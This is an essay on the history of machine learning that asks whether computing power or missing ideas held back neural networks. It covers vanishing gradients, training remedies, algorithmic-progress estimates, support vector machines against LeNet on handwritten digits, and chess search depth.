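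He concludes that neural networks would not have won in the 1970s in any alternative history. Earlier convolutional networks would have sped up progress only a little, and backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference because there were hardly any computers to run it on. In his view, the field had plenty of ideas but no way to tell the good ones from the bad. *Why GOFAI failed* (2023), an essay on the decline of hand-programmed AI, supports this view, noting that many neural-network designs and learning methods never worked at scale either, so a sponsor in 2005 would have had to pick the right one from a long list.

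GPT-2's results show how the trap can work. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model and tested them on guessing the last word of a passage. From smallest to largest, the models got 46%, 55%, 60% and 63% right, while the best earlier system got 59%. A group that could train only the two smaller models would have scored below that system and might well have given up. But if the group had plotted its results against model size, it would have seen them rising, even with models much smaller than GPT-2. Gwern asks which graph he should have believed in the 1990s and cannot remember one. Researchers could have drawn such a graph earlier for the tasks of the day, so his claim that the trap was inescapable seems too strong.

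### Was foresight the scarce input?

If a 2005 machine could have trained GPT-2, and people would have used it had they known the result, then it seems they lacked foresight rather than compute. Events after 2019 give this objection some force. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalls that most people, himself included, were surprised when GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, kept gaining from its size. He also notes that GPT-3 was cheap compared with government or commercial budgets. By 2020 the machines, the money and a working example all existed, and people still underestimated what a larger run would bring.

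The objection is weaker for earlier decades, because people learned which networks to build mainly from experiments, which needed compute. Moravec correctly predicted in the 1990s that more computing power would favour programs that learn, but nobody could tell from his prediction which network to build. Similarly, *nature of progress in deep learning*, a forum post signed "Andrej", finds no single action that would have brought AlexNet forward ten years, only many small improvements to shared software and hardware.

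If computation on BlueGene/L cost about 150 times as much as on the rented machines of 2019, which is probably an overestimate, training the smaller transformer would have cost about $20,000 in 2005. A large company could easily have paid for that run and even a few dozen failures, but it would have had little reason to, since neural networks were far out of favour. The Understanding AI article describes a 2008 computer science course at Princeton that left its author with the impression that they were a backwater. For such a company, low expectations were probably a greater obstacle in 2005 than the price of computing, while for a university group the price alone would have ruled out most of the search.

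## Whether the missing ideas themselves waited on computing power

Until about 2006, researchers who added layers to a neural network usually found that it learned worse. AlexNet has eight layers of weights, so researchers had to learn how to train deep networks before they could build it. If the computers of the 1990s were too slow for them to learn this, a shortage of compute delayed the ideas as well as the results.

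### Why deep networks failed to learn

Sepp Hochreiter worked out the main cause in his 1991 diploma thesis, supervised by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group at IDSIA later trained the very large MNIST networks. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Schmidhuber calls it the fundamental problem of deep learning. Most people now call it the vanishing gradient.

Corrections shrink on their way down the network because, at each layer, backpropagation multiplies them by a weight and by the slope of the unit's S-shaped function. A common choice was the sigmoid, s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any sum x into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is s × (1 − s), which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are about 1, ten layers therefore multiply the correction by at most

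0.25^10 ≈ 0.00000095,

so the bottom layer learns about a million times more slowly than the top one.

Larger weights don't easily fix this. A weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25, but only while the unit's output stays near 0.5. Large weights tend to push the output towards 0 or 1, and at 0.99 the slope is only about 0.01. If the outputs do stay near 0.5 and the weights are 8, the correction doubles at every layer and is about a thousand times too large after ten. Glauner (2015), in *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describes the same dilemma for starting weights: if they are small, the lower layers hardly change, and if they are large, training gets stuck at the outset.

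The one-in-a-million figure applies to a chain with a single unit in each layer. In a real network, corrections reach a unit by many routes and add up, and some S-shaped functions have a steeper slope. The usual problem was therefore very slow training, which more computation could sometimes overcome, as it did for IDSIA's nine-layer MNIST network in 2010.

### The remedies and their forerunners

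Researchers adopted several remedies between 2006 and 2013. The best known at first was layer-by-layer pretraining, which Geoffrey Hinton's group popularized in 2006. The computer trains the bottom layer alone, without labels, to find regularities in the raw input, then trains each higher layer on the output of the one below. Backpropagation adjusts the whole network only after every layer has sensible weights.

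IDSIA's plain networks showed that deep networks could work without pretraining, which many people had concluded was necessary. Pretraining may have mattered most because it persuaded researchers to try deep networks again.

A simpler remedy is to choose starting weights of the right size. If a unit adds up n inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size w, the sum has a typical size of w × √n, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. With 1,000 inputs and weights of about 0.01, the signal shrinks to a third of its size at each layer and to a hundred-thousandth after ten layers. With weights of about 0.1, the signal triples at each layer until every S-shaped unit is stuck at one end of its range. With weights of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, the signal keeps its size.

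The corrections travelling down the network follow the same rule, with the number of a unit's outputs instead of its inputs. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a compromise between the two, giving the weights a typical size of √(2 / (inputs + outputs)). Ilya Sutskever and others reported in 2013 that well-chosen starting weights, together with momentum, let plain gradient descent match much more complicated training methods on deep networks. Momentum, which researchers had used since the 1980s, keeps each weight moving in the direction of its recent changes.

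The rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for positive sums, so a correction can pass through ten active units without shrinking. This helps explain the sixfold reduction in training steps that AlexNet's creators measured.

Dropout reduces overfitting by randomly removing units during training. According to Glauner, training usually keeps each hidden unit with a probability of about 0.5 and each input with a probability of about 0.8. A network with n units has 2^n possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and the final network roughly averages them.

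None of this was entirely new, as the table shows. Most of the early dates come from Schmidhuber.

| Idea | Early version | Widely adopted | Effect in a small test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 1991, for networks that read sequences | 2006 | Not needed for a record on MNIST by 2010 |
| Starting weights matched to layer size | 1989, in the zip-code network | 2010 | Slight in narrow layers, large in wide ones |
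| Rectified linear units | 1969 | 2010–2012 | No substantial change in the zip-code network, six times fewer steps on small photographs |
| Dropout | 1990, as the "stochastic delta rule" | 2012 | Helped cut errors from 43 to 32 in Karpathy's rebuild |

Schmidhuber acknowledges that he is an interested party. Much of his history argues that others received credit for work done by him, his students or neglected earlier researchers. A historian who knows which ideas succeeded can nearly always find a forerunner, and there must have been many equally promising ideas that nobody now looks up. Even so, the 40-year gap for rectified linear units is hard to explain by the difficulty of thinking of them.

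### What a workstation could have shown

A deep network can be small enough for an old computer. Suppose a researcher in 1989 had passed the zip-code digits through nine hidden layers of 30 units each. With the output layer, that makes ten layers and about 15,000 weights. At the same 23 passes through 7,291 digits, training takes

15,180 weights × 167,693 presentations × 6 FLOP ≈ 15 billion FLOP,

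or about 17 hours on the SUN-4/260. In a week one workstation could have compared the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit and tried several sizes of starting weight. It is hard to argue that these remedies waited for a faster machine.

But the researcher would have learned how to train a ten-layer network without learning what it was useful for. The zip-code network had fewer layers and already got almost every training digit right. Even with MNIST and a graphics card, IDSIA's nine-layer network made more errors than a four-layer one with fewer weights. Glauner notes that one hidden layer is enough for most classification problems if people choose the input features well, and most researchers worked that way. Depth helps when a network must find its own features in something as varied as colour photographs, and that took far more data and computation.

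The problems that the remedies solve are also hard to notice in small networks. Starting weights of about 0.1 are the right size for layers of 100 units and fail badly only in much wider layers, which few people in 1990 had enough computing power to train.

Researchers could have invented dropout in 1990, but slow computers gave them a reason to prefer the Bell Labs group's way of reducing overfitting, a network with fewer free parameters. Dropout keeps the network large and lengthens training. It becomes attractive when a small network can't learn the task well enough, as with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

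Another obstacle was that small improvements were hard to detect. The gain from Karpathy's new optimiser was small enough that it could have been mostly luck. To detect such gains reliably, a group in 1989 would have needed a larger test set and repeated runs, which would have taken several times the computation.

Recurrent networks are the best evidence against the claim that the missing ideas waited on computing power. They process a sequence one item at a time and feed their own results back in, so each item acts like another layer. A tiny network reading 1,000 items is effectively 1,000 layers deep, which makes the vanishing gradient obvious on a cheap computer. Schmidhuber reports that his pretraining method solved problems more than 1,000 steps deep by 1993, when computers were about a million times slower per dollar than in 2022. Hochreiter's analysis also led to the LSTM, which he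 and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It largely avoids the vanishing gradient by letting errors flow back unchanged.

In this case, researchers with slow machines found, explained and fixed the fault within about six years. Wide use took much longer. Schmidhuber says that after a promising language experiment in 2001, computing had to become about 1,000 times cheaper before Google Translate switched to LSTMs in 2016.

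Slow computers probably held back ideas more directly before 1985. Thompson and colleagues quote Frank Rosenblatt, a builder of early neural networks, who wrote in 1960 that "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive" as connections multiply. Schmidhuber dates the general method of backpropagation to 1970. The experiments that made it popular came around 1985, when computing was about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970 and the wealthier laboratories had their first desktop computers.

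Yet some people trained deep networks on the machines of the time. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method in 1965 that added one layer at a time, fitted it to the data and removed the units that did not help on separate examples. By 1971 they had an eight-layer network.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

Modern experiments can test how much an idea's value depends on the size of the network. Hernandez and Brown separated the effect of better methods from that of faster hardware by holding accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level. They found that the computing power needed to reach that accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would have given about an 11-fold gain over the same period, so better methods contributed more than faster chips. But the calculation leaves out the resources used to find those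 methods.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how much computation algorithmic improvements saved in language models. The researchers took a small transformer, undid later improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computation each version needed to reach the same performance. These improvements included changes to activation functions, normalisation (keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range) and optimisers. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

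With generous allowances for better text and other methods they did not test, they got less than 100-fold at small scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold progress between 2012 and 2023. The likeliest explanation for much of the gap is that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run. The researchers extrapolated their results to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got 3,360-fold, made up as follows:

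- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better division of the budget between network size and training text
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that hardware would have gained by doubling every two years.

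Small experiments can mislead researchers about how to divide computing power between network size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Later work found that network size and training text should grow together, and that the OpenAI researchers had misjudged the balance partly because their test networks were small. Close to the sizes in the original tests, the two rules do about equally well.

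Schmidhuber claims to have published a close relative of the transformer in 1991, though many would dispute how close it was. Even if researchers had had the whole design then, they would have had no machine powerful enough to reveal its largest advantages. This is the best case for the claim that the ideas themselves waited on computing power, and it concerns the design of the network more than how it is trained.

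The estimates are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Researchers also long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than newer optimisers for training transformers, until one group found settings that nearly closed the difference.

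### How much compute ideas take

Another approach is to add up the computation behind ideas that succeeded. To find out whether limits on computing power would slow AI research, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used to train two leading open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the FLOP used in the experiments in each method's original paper. About half the methods needed no more FLOP than GPT-2's training run, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

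That is modest by 2025 standards but not by those of the 1990s. The last two columns of the table apply Barnett's totals to a 500-MIPS desktop computer, counting one instruction as one FLOP, and to the fastest supercomputer of 1997, running at 17% of its rated speed.

| Method | FLOP in the original experiments | Desktop, 1998 | Supercomputer, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into common word pieces) | 9 × 10^18 | 570 years | 1.7 years |
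| AdamW optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1,100 years | 3.3 years |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 2,500 years | 7.5 years |
| RMSNorm (a form of normalisation) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 8,700 years | 26 years |

These totals show how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, and they could often have used less. Karpathy's test of AdamW on the zip-code digits would have taken three days on the SUN-4/260, using less than a hundred-millionth of the FLOP in the original AdamW paper. But his result was far less convincing, and stronger evidence was one benefit of the extra computation.

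The totals are also too low because Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites experienced engineers who say that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so weeding them out requires larger runs.

A quarter of Barnett's methods needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and a short test is enough to show that they work. But many of them need powerful hardware even for that short test. ZeRO, a way of spreading one network's training over many chips, used machines rated at 50 quadrillion FLOP/s. Researchers in 1995 didn't have the computing power to test ZeRO, but this hardly mattered because nobody then had the problem it solves.

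### From today's laboratories to the 1990s

Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labour were good substitutes when they measured compute in FLOP, but not when they measured it in frontier-sized experiments. Different assumptions about whether a small experiment can stand in for a large one also explain this conflict.

To count those experiments, they divided a company's research compute by its training compute and multiplied by x, a factor for how well small runs predict large ones. If a run a thousandth the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. But they had the ratio of research to training compute for only one company in one year, and assumed it was one-third for every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

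Their x is still a useful way to think about the 1990s. AlexNet's run of 470 quadrillion FLOP would have taken a 500-MIPS desktop of 1998 about 30 years. If an experiment a thousandth the size had been just as informative, it would have taken 11 days, and a patient student could have done the research. The language-model experiments suggest x is large for changes such as normalisation and the choice of optimiser, whose benefit hardly varied with size. It is much smaller for a new network design, where a small run may lead to the wrong conclusion.

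Research since then has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, cite an estimate that training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest, rates that would compound to 58-fold and 9,500-fold over a decade. But they say the data on research inputs are poor. The most informative test would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, which they consider expensive. *Verifying Restrictions* likewise concludes that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute limits their research.

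"Small" also means different things in the two periods. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers starts at 10^16 FLOP, which is about 160,000 times the zip-code run and would have taken that 1998 desktop seven or eight months. Most experiments of the 1990s used far less computation than anyone has measured, and the transformer's advantage may well disappear at that scale. The economic estimates come from companies that could choose between hiring another researcher and renting more chips, a choice that few university groups had.

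Today's researchers have also repeatedly seen larger networks succeed, so a modest gain on a small network can be a reason to try a bigger one. In the mid-1990s, a researcher who got a ten-layer network to work would have expected a larger version to do worse, according to the theory that LeCun's group relied on.

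## Why support vector machines displaced neural networks in the 1990s

Vladimir Vapnik, whose theory gave LeCun's group a reason to keep its networks small, worked in the same laboratory at Bell Labs. In the 1990s he and his colleagues there developed a rival to neural networks, the support vector machine (SVM). It classifies each new case by comparing it with stored examples through a similarity function called the kernel. By 2008, many researchers had left neural networks for SVMs. Their move would support the view that compute was the binding constraint if they left because computers were slow, but SVMs also had advantages that faster computers would not have removed.

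### How a support vector machine works

An image of 256 pixels is a list of 256 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 256-dimensional space. To tell 8s from other digits, the simplest classifier looks for a flat boundary with the 8s on one side and everything else on the other. If one such boundary exists, many do. An SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, date this idea to 1965.

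The boundary consists of the points x where w · x + b = 0. Here w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Let y be +1 for an 8 and −1 for any other digit, and scale w so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 2 divided by the length of w, so the widest margin comes from the shortest w that satisfies

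y_i × (w · x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The examples nearest to the boundary are the support vectors. They alone determine where it lies, and deleting any other example would change nothing. The score of a new image x is

Σ α_i y_i (x_i · x) + b,

where α_i is a weight that training gives to each example, and which is zero for every example that isn't a support vector.

Few real problems have a flat boundary between classes. One remedy is to add products of pixels as extra coordinates, since a flat boundary in the larger space is a curved one in the original. But a 256-pixel image has about 10^16 products of up to seven pixels. In 1992 Vapnik and two colleagues pointed out that the score can be calculated from dot products between pairs of images in the larger space, and that a kernel gives these without calculating the extra coordinates.

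For images of just two pixels, a and b, the extra coordinates up to pairs can be written as (1, √2a, √2b, a², b², √2ab). For the images (1, 2) and (3, 1), the dot product of the two longer lists is

1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 36.

The kernel (u · v + 1)² gives the same answer directly, since (3 + 2 + 1)² = 36. For 256 pixels and products of up to seven pixels, computing the kernel (u · v + 1)^7 takes fewer than 300 multiplications.

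In 1995 Cortes and Vapnik added the soft margin, which lets some training examples fall on the wrong side of the margin. The user chooses a number, C, that sets how much weight these errors get relative to a wide margin. Without the soft margin, one mislabelled digit could make the training problem unsolvable.

The method also came with a guarantee about its error rate on new cases. If the boundary separates the training examples perfectly, removing an example that is not a support vector and training again leaves the boundary unchanged, so the removed example is still classified correctly. Only support vectors can produce errors in this test, so the expected error rate on new cases is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of coordinates does not appear in this bound, so a boundary in a space of 10^16 dimensions can still work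 well on new images. LeCun's group had no comparable explanation for its large fully connected network.

### One answer or many

Training an SVM means minimizing a function with a single lowest point, so any correct procedure gives the same classifier for the same data, kernel and C. As Glauner explains, a neural network's error has many low points, and training often stops at one that is not the lowest. Where it stops depends partly on the random starting weights. Someone who got a poor result in 1995 could not easily tell whether the method was wrong for the problem, the settings were bad or the run was unlucky.

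A neural network also had many more settings than an SVM. The user had to choose the number of layers, the units in each, the connections between them, the size of the starting weights, the size of each training step and when to stop training. Glauner notes that the published advice on choosing an architecture is contradictory. Campbell (2000) writes in a tutorial that SVMs are attractive partly because they have few free parameters and don't require the user to find an architecture by experiment.

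The guarantee of a single answer covers only the best boundary for a given kernel and a given C, and the user may have picked a bad kernel. Even so, an SVM needed fewer trial runs, and trial runs were slow. If one run takes 20 days, trying ten settings takes more than half a year. Slow computers therefore favoured the method with fewer settings, even where a single run took about as long.

### Results on handwritten digits

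Cortes and Vapnik first tested their method on 7,300 training and 2,000 test digits from the US Postal Service, similar to the data that LeCun's 1989 network learned from. They trained ten classifiers, one for each digit, and chose the digit whose classifier scored highest. With a flat boundary, the error was 12.0%. Allowing products of two pixels reduced it to 4.7%, and with the limit set anywhere from three to seven pixels, it stayed between 4.2% and 4.4%. They list errors of 6.6% for the best ordinary two-layer network, 5.1% for the convolutional network LeNet 1 and 2.5% for people. They report that the SVM trained faster than LeNet 1.

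The support vector machine made about 16 fewer errors than LeNet 1 on 2,000 digits, and chance alone could shift each error count by about ten. Cortes and Vapnik also straightened, centred and smoothed the digits beforehand, which may explain some of the gain. Still, a general method had at least matched a network that specialists had designed to read digits.

The larger test used MNIST's 60,000 training digits. LeCun, Cortes and Vapnik all worked on the comparison, so neither side could easily have biased it. LeCun and colleagues converted all times to Sparc 10 workstation times and estimated the uncertainty in the error rates at about 0.1 percentage points.

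| Method | Error | Training time (days) | Time to read one digit (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar stored digits) | 2.4% | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 7 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 3 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| SVM | 1.1% | 10 | 2 | 11 |

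The lowest error rate, 0.7%, came from three LeNet 4 networks that voted together, which took 35 days to train. Neural networks were therefore slightly more accurate than the SVM. The SVM was also 50 times slower than LeNet 5 at reading a digit and used about 45 times the memory, because it had to keep some 25,000 training images and compare each new digit with them.

The SVM result probably impressed other researchers because it had taken so little work. The benchmark ran for two weeks, so Cortes and Vapnik had time for only one type of kernel, and they did no preprocessing. Their classifier still matched LeNet 4, which the laboratory had developed through years of experiments. It also had no built-in knowledge of images, and LeCun and colleagues remarked that it would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

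By 1998, SVMs that also learned from shifted copies of their support vectors had matched LeNet 5 trained on distorted digits, with an error rate of 0.8%. An ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiply-adds to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet 5, although a compressed version needed only 650,000 at an error rate of 1.1%. In 2002 an SVM set the lowest error rate reported on MNIST until then, and a convolutional network beat it the next year. For a bank or post office, the difference in speed would have mattered more than these small differences in accuracy.

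### The cost of comparing every pair

Training an SVM requires the kernel value for each pair of training examples. For n examples the full table has n² entries, which at 4 bytes each take

7,291² × 4 bytes ≈ 0.2 GB for the zip-code digits,

60,000² × 4 bytes ≈ 14 GB for MNIST,

1,200,000² × 4 bytes ≈ 5.8 TB for the ImageNet contest.

No ordinary workstation of the 1990s could hold in memory even the table of kernel values for every pair of MNIST training examples. Platt notes in *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines* that such a table outgrew 128 megabytes at about 4,000 examples, which implies 8 bytes per entry.

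Researchers avoided storing the full table because most examples end up with a weight of zero. Vapnik's method, chunking, solves the problem for a small batch, keeps only the examples with non-zero weights, adds the examples that the current boundary handles worst, and repeats. This shrinks the table to the number of support vectors squared, which can still be too big on a large problem. A later method, decomposition, keeps the batch at a fixed size and swaps examples in and out.

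Platt's method took this to its limit by changing only two weights at a time. It cannot change just one, because the weights must satisfy Σ α_i y_i = 0. A short formula gives the best values for the two weights, and the computer needs only the kernel values that involve those two examples, which it can calculate when needed and then discard. Platt trained the MNIST classifier for the digit 8 in about 5.4 hours on a 266-megahertz Pentium II, against 9.2 hours for chunking. If the other nine digits took as long, training all ten classifiers took a little over two days. Training LeNet 5 on a 200-megahertz server processor took two to three days.

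These methods solved the memory problem but only slowed the growth in training time. In Platt's measurements, training time grew roughly as n to a power between 1.0 and 2.6 for his method and between 2.0 and 3.1 for chunking, where n is the number of examples. *Improved working set selection for LaRank* gives the usual range for SVMs as between n² and n³. If time grows as n², going from MNIST to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs multiplies it by 400, even if each photograph were as small as an MNIST digit.

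A neural network trains on one example at a time and keeps only the updated weights. If the network stays the same size, twice as many examples take twice as long and need no more memory. But people usually enlarge a network when they get more data, so the next table compares the work of filling half the kernel table (the other half is its mirror image) with the work of training the network people actually used on each dataset. It counts 20 passes through the training data for LeNet 5 and one dot product of the raw pixels for each kernel entry.

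| Training set | Kernel values, each pair once | Network actually trained |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 zip-code digits | 14 billion FLOP | 64 billion FLOP (1989 network) |
| 60,000 MNIST digits | 2.8 trillion FLOP | 2.4 trillion FLOP (LeNet 5) |
| 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 220 quadrillion FLOP | 470 quadrillion FLOP (AlexNet) |

Calculating the kernel values took less than a quarter as much arithmetic as the network on the zip-code digits, slightly more than the network on MNIST, and about half as much on ImageNet. The kernel figures are lower bounds, since a solver that cannot store the full table of kernel values has to calculate many of them more than once. But they suggest that the amount of arithmetic was not what separated the two methods, even in 2012.

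A trained SVM could be slow to use. Bakır, Bottou and Weston describe how the number of support vectors grows linearly with the number of training examples, which slows both training and prediction. The MNIST SVM kept about 40% of its training images as support vectors. If an ImageNet SVM on raw pixels kept the same share, it would have to compare each new photograph with 500,000 stored ones. That would take about 75 billion multiply-adds, a hundred times as many as AlexNet needs.

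### Why researchers switched

Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* collects remarks from podcast interviews with Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another long-standing advocate of neural networks. Hinton says that interest in neural networks died in the 1990s because other methods "were easier for a novice to apply" and did as well or better on many problems. He mentions hardware only when he explains why networks came back. One would expect a researcher who blamed slow computers for the field's setbacks to cite them for the decline too, so his account deserves some weight.

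SVMs were not easy to use at first, though. In the late 1990s, Platt wrote that only a small group of researchers used them, and suggested that existing training programs were slow, complex and hard to write. The inner loop of his own program took only a short piece of C code. By then others could also use SVMLight, a ready-made package. Neural networks were harder to use, and the Bell Labs group trained its own with in-house software written in its own dialect of Lisp. In 2000 a newcomer could get a respectable result from an SVM in an afternoon, while only a few laboratories knew how to train a convolutional network. SVMs therefore displaced neural networks mostly after 1998, and mostly in research. Networks from LeCun's group continued to read bank checks, at one point more than 10% of all those deposited in the United States, according to a book that Understanding AI quotes.

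LeCun, in the same collection of interviews, points to a shortage of data. Computer vision datasets had a few thousand examples, and a convolutional network trained on one learned the training set perfectly but did much worse than the established methods on new images. He and his colleagues found several improvements that brought networks roughly level, all of which, he says, became unnecessary with plenty of data, very large networks and very fast computers. On a small dataset, the margin gives an SVM built-in protection against overfitting, whereas users of neural networks had to add protections themselves, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping the training early. Of the explanations, LeCun's fits the measurements best. The SVM was slightly ahead with 7,300 digits, and the best networks were ahead with 60,000.

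Slow computers do not directly explain the switch to SVMs, because they slowed SVMs as well. In the 1995 comparison, the SVM trained in half the time LeNet 5 needed, probably too small a difference to make many people switch, and it was far slower to run once trained. Slow computers had a larger indirect effect, by limiting which networks researchers tried. LeCun and colleagues wrote that five years earlier they had not even considered a network as complex as LeNet 5, because it would have needed several months of training and more data than anyone had. Faster machines alone would have given them little reason to consider it, since they would still have had only a few thousand examples.

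They also predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as training databases grew. Bordes, Ertekin and colleagues (2005) describe the conditions for this. In the preceding decade, processors had become 100 times faster and hard disks 1,000 times bigger. If a dataset grows as much as the disk, an SVM whose computation rises with the square of the data needs a million times more computation, which takes 10,000 times longer on the faster processor. A network of fixed size needs 1,000 times more computation, which takes ten times longer.

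On that arithmetic, researchers should have begun returning to neural networks by about 2005, at least for problems with a lot of data. Few did, and opinion in the field seems to be part of the reason. Bengio recalls that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks, because they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers. Some papers were rejected, he thinks for bad reasons. Fei-Fei Li, who ran the ImageNet contest, writes that in 2012 most of her colleagues saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". Bengio's account may be biased, since he was on the side that eventually won and rejected authors seldom agree with their reviewers. But it explains why so few people checked whether the verdict of the 1990s still held, which speed and accuracy do not explain.

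### Kernel methods with more data and faster machines

If SVMs beat neural networks only because compute was scarce, they should have fallen behind once it became plentiful. If scarce compute also limited SVMs, faster machines should have improved them too. Measuring the effect of compute alone requires running the losing method with more of it.

On handwritten digits, kernel methods used much more data successfully. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2006) trained an SVM on 8 million examples with a single processor and reported results as good as any at the time. The full kernel table would have taken 256 terabytes. Their program went through the examples in sequence and concentrated computation on those most likely to affect the boundary. The success came mostly from a better algorithm, since a single processor in 2006 had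 modest computing power. The result provides little evidence about harder problems, because by then there was almost no error left to remove on digits.

ImageNet was a harder test. AlexNet had about as many photographs to learn from as the SVMs that won the contest in 2010 and 2011, but its error was about ten points lower. The groups did not have equal computing power, but by the estimate above, computing the kernel values for the whole contest would have taken less arithmetic than training AlexNet, and SVMs had been running on graphics cards since 2008. Nobody seems to have thought a kernel on raw photographs worth trying, with good reason. Two photographs of leopards may have almost no pixels in common, and a kernel that works equally well on scrambled images cannot use the arrangement of the pixels, which holds most of the information. Contestants therefore gave their SVMs features that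 people had designed, such as counts of edges in different directions. More computing power would not have improved those features, whereas AlexNet learned its own.

Researchers have since given kernel methods far more computing power. In 2014 Po-Sen Huang and colleagues reported that kernel methods matched deep neural networks on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues used many GPUs to run kernel methods on up to five million examples, for which the table of kernel values for every pair of examples would take 100 terabytes. They correctly classified about 91% of images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which was a record for a pure kernel method. Convolutional networks had passed 95% by 2016.

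That gap is smaller than most people in 2012 would have guessed, but computing power alone did not narrow it. Adlam and colleagues used kernels derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide neural networks, not the kernels of the 1990s, and the kernels that work best on photographs copy the design of convolutional networks. A Bell Labs researcher given a modern GPU cluster in 1995 would have lacked both these kernels and the photographs to train them on.

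## Chess and Go playing strength as hardware got faster

Chess programs are the closest thing to a long experiment on how faster computers affect the performance of a fixed method. In 1950 Claude Shannon published a paper on how to program a computer to play chess. Soon afterwards Alan Turing wrote a chess program that he had to carry out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. Nearly every program since has combined two operations, searching through future positions and judging how good they are (Thompson, Ge and Manso, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, 2022).

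### Searching the tree of moves

To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of plies (a ply is one move by one side) and scores the position it has reached, for example by comparing the two sides' pieces. Then it works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move with the best score for that player.

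A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a six-ply search covers about 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to an even position at worst. If it then finds that the opponent's first reply to move B wins a queen, it can skip the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A.

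The saving is greatest if the program always tries the best move first, because it then needs only one reply to reject each bad move. With this ordering, a six-ply search examines about 86,000 positions. *A short history of computer chess* puts the number at roughly the square root of the full count. Each extra ply therefore multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9, which takes 2.6 doublings of speed to offset. Estimates for real programs are close to this, at five or six times per ply.

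In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and a typical position has about 250 legal moves. Searching one ply deeper takes about 16 times as much work (√250), which requires four doublings of computer speed. If computers double in speed every two years, a chess program gains a ply about every five years and a Go program about every eight.

### Elo ratings

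The Elo scale expresses playing strength as a number, and only differences between ratings matter. If one player has a rating D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives a player an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. An average tournament player is rated around 1,500, and Garry Kasparov was rated about 2,850 in 1997.

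### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a chess machine called Belle with a colleague, using about $20,000 worth of chips. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become*, Belle searched eight plies deep when it won its first North American computer championship in 1978, and in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master.

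Thompson measured the effect of depth by having two copies of Belle play each other, one searching a ply deeper. In his first experiment, with depths from three to eight plies and 20 games per match, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points, or nearly 100 points for each doubling of speed. In a second experiment, with 300 games and depths up to nine plies, an extra ply added 217 points, and the gains seemed to shrink slightly beyond six plies.

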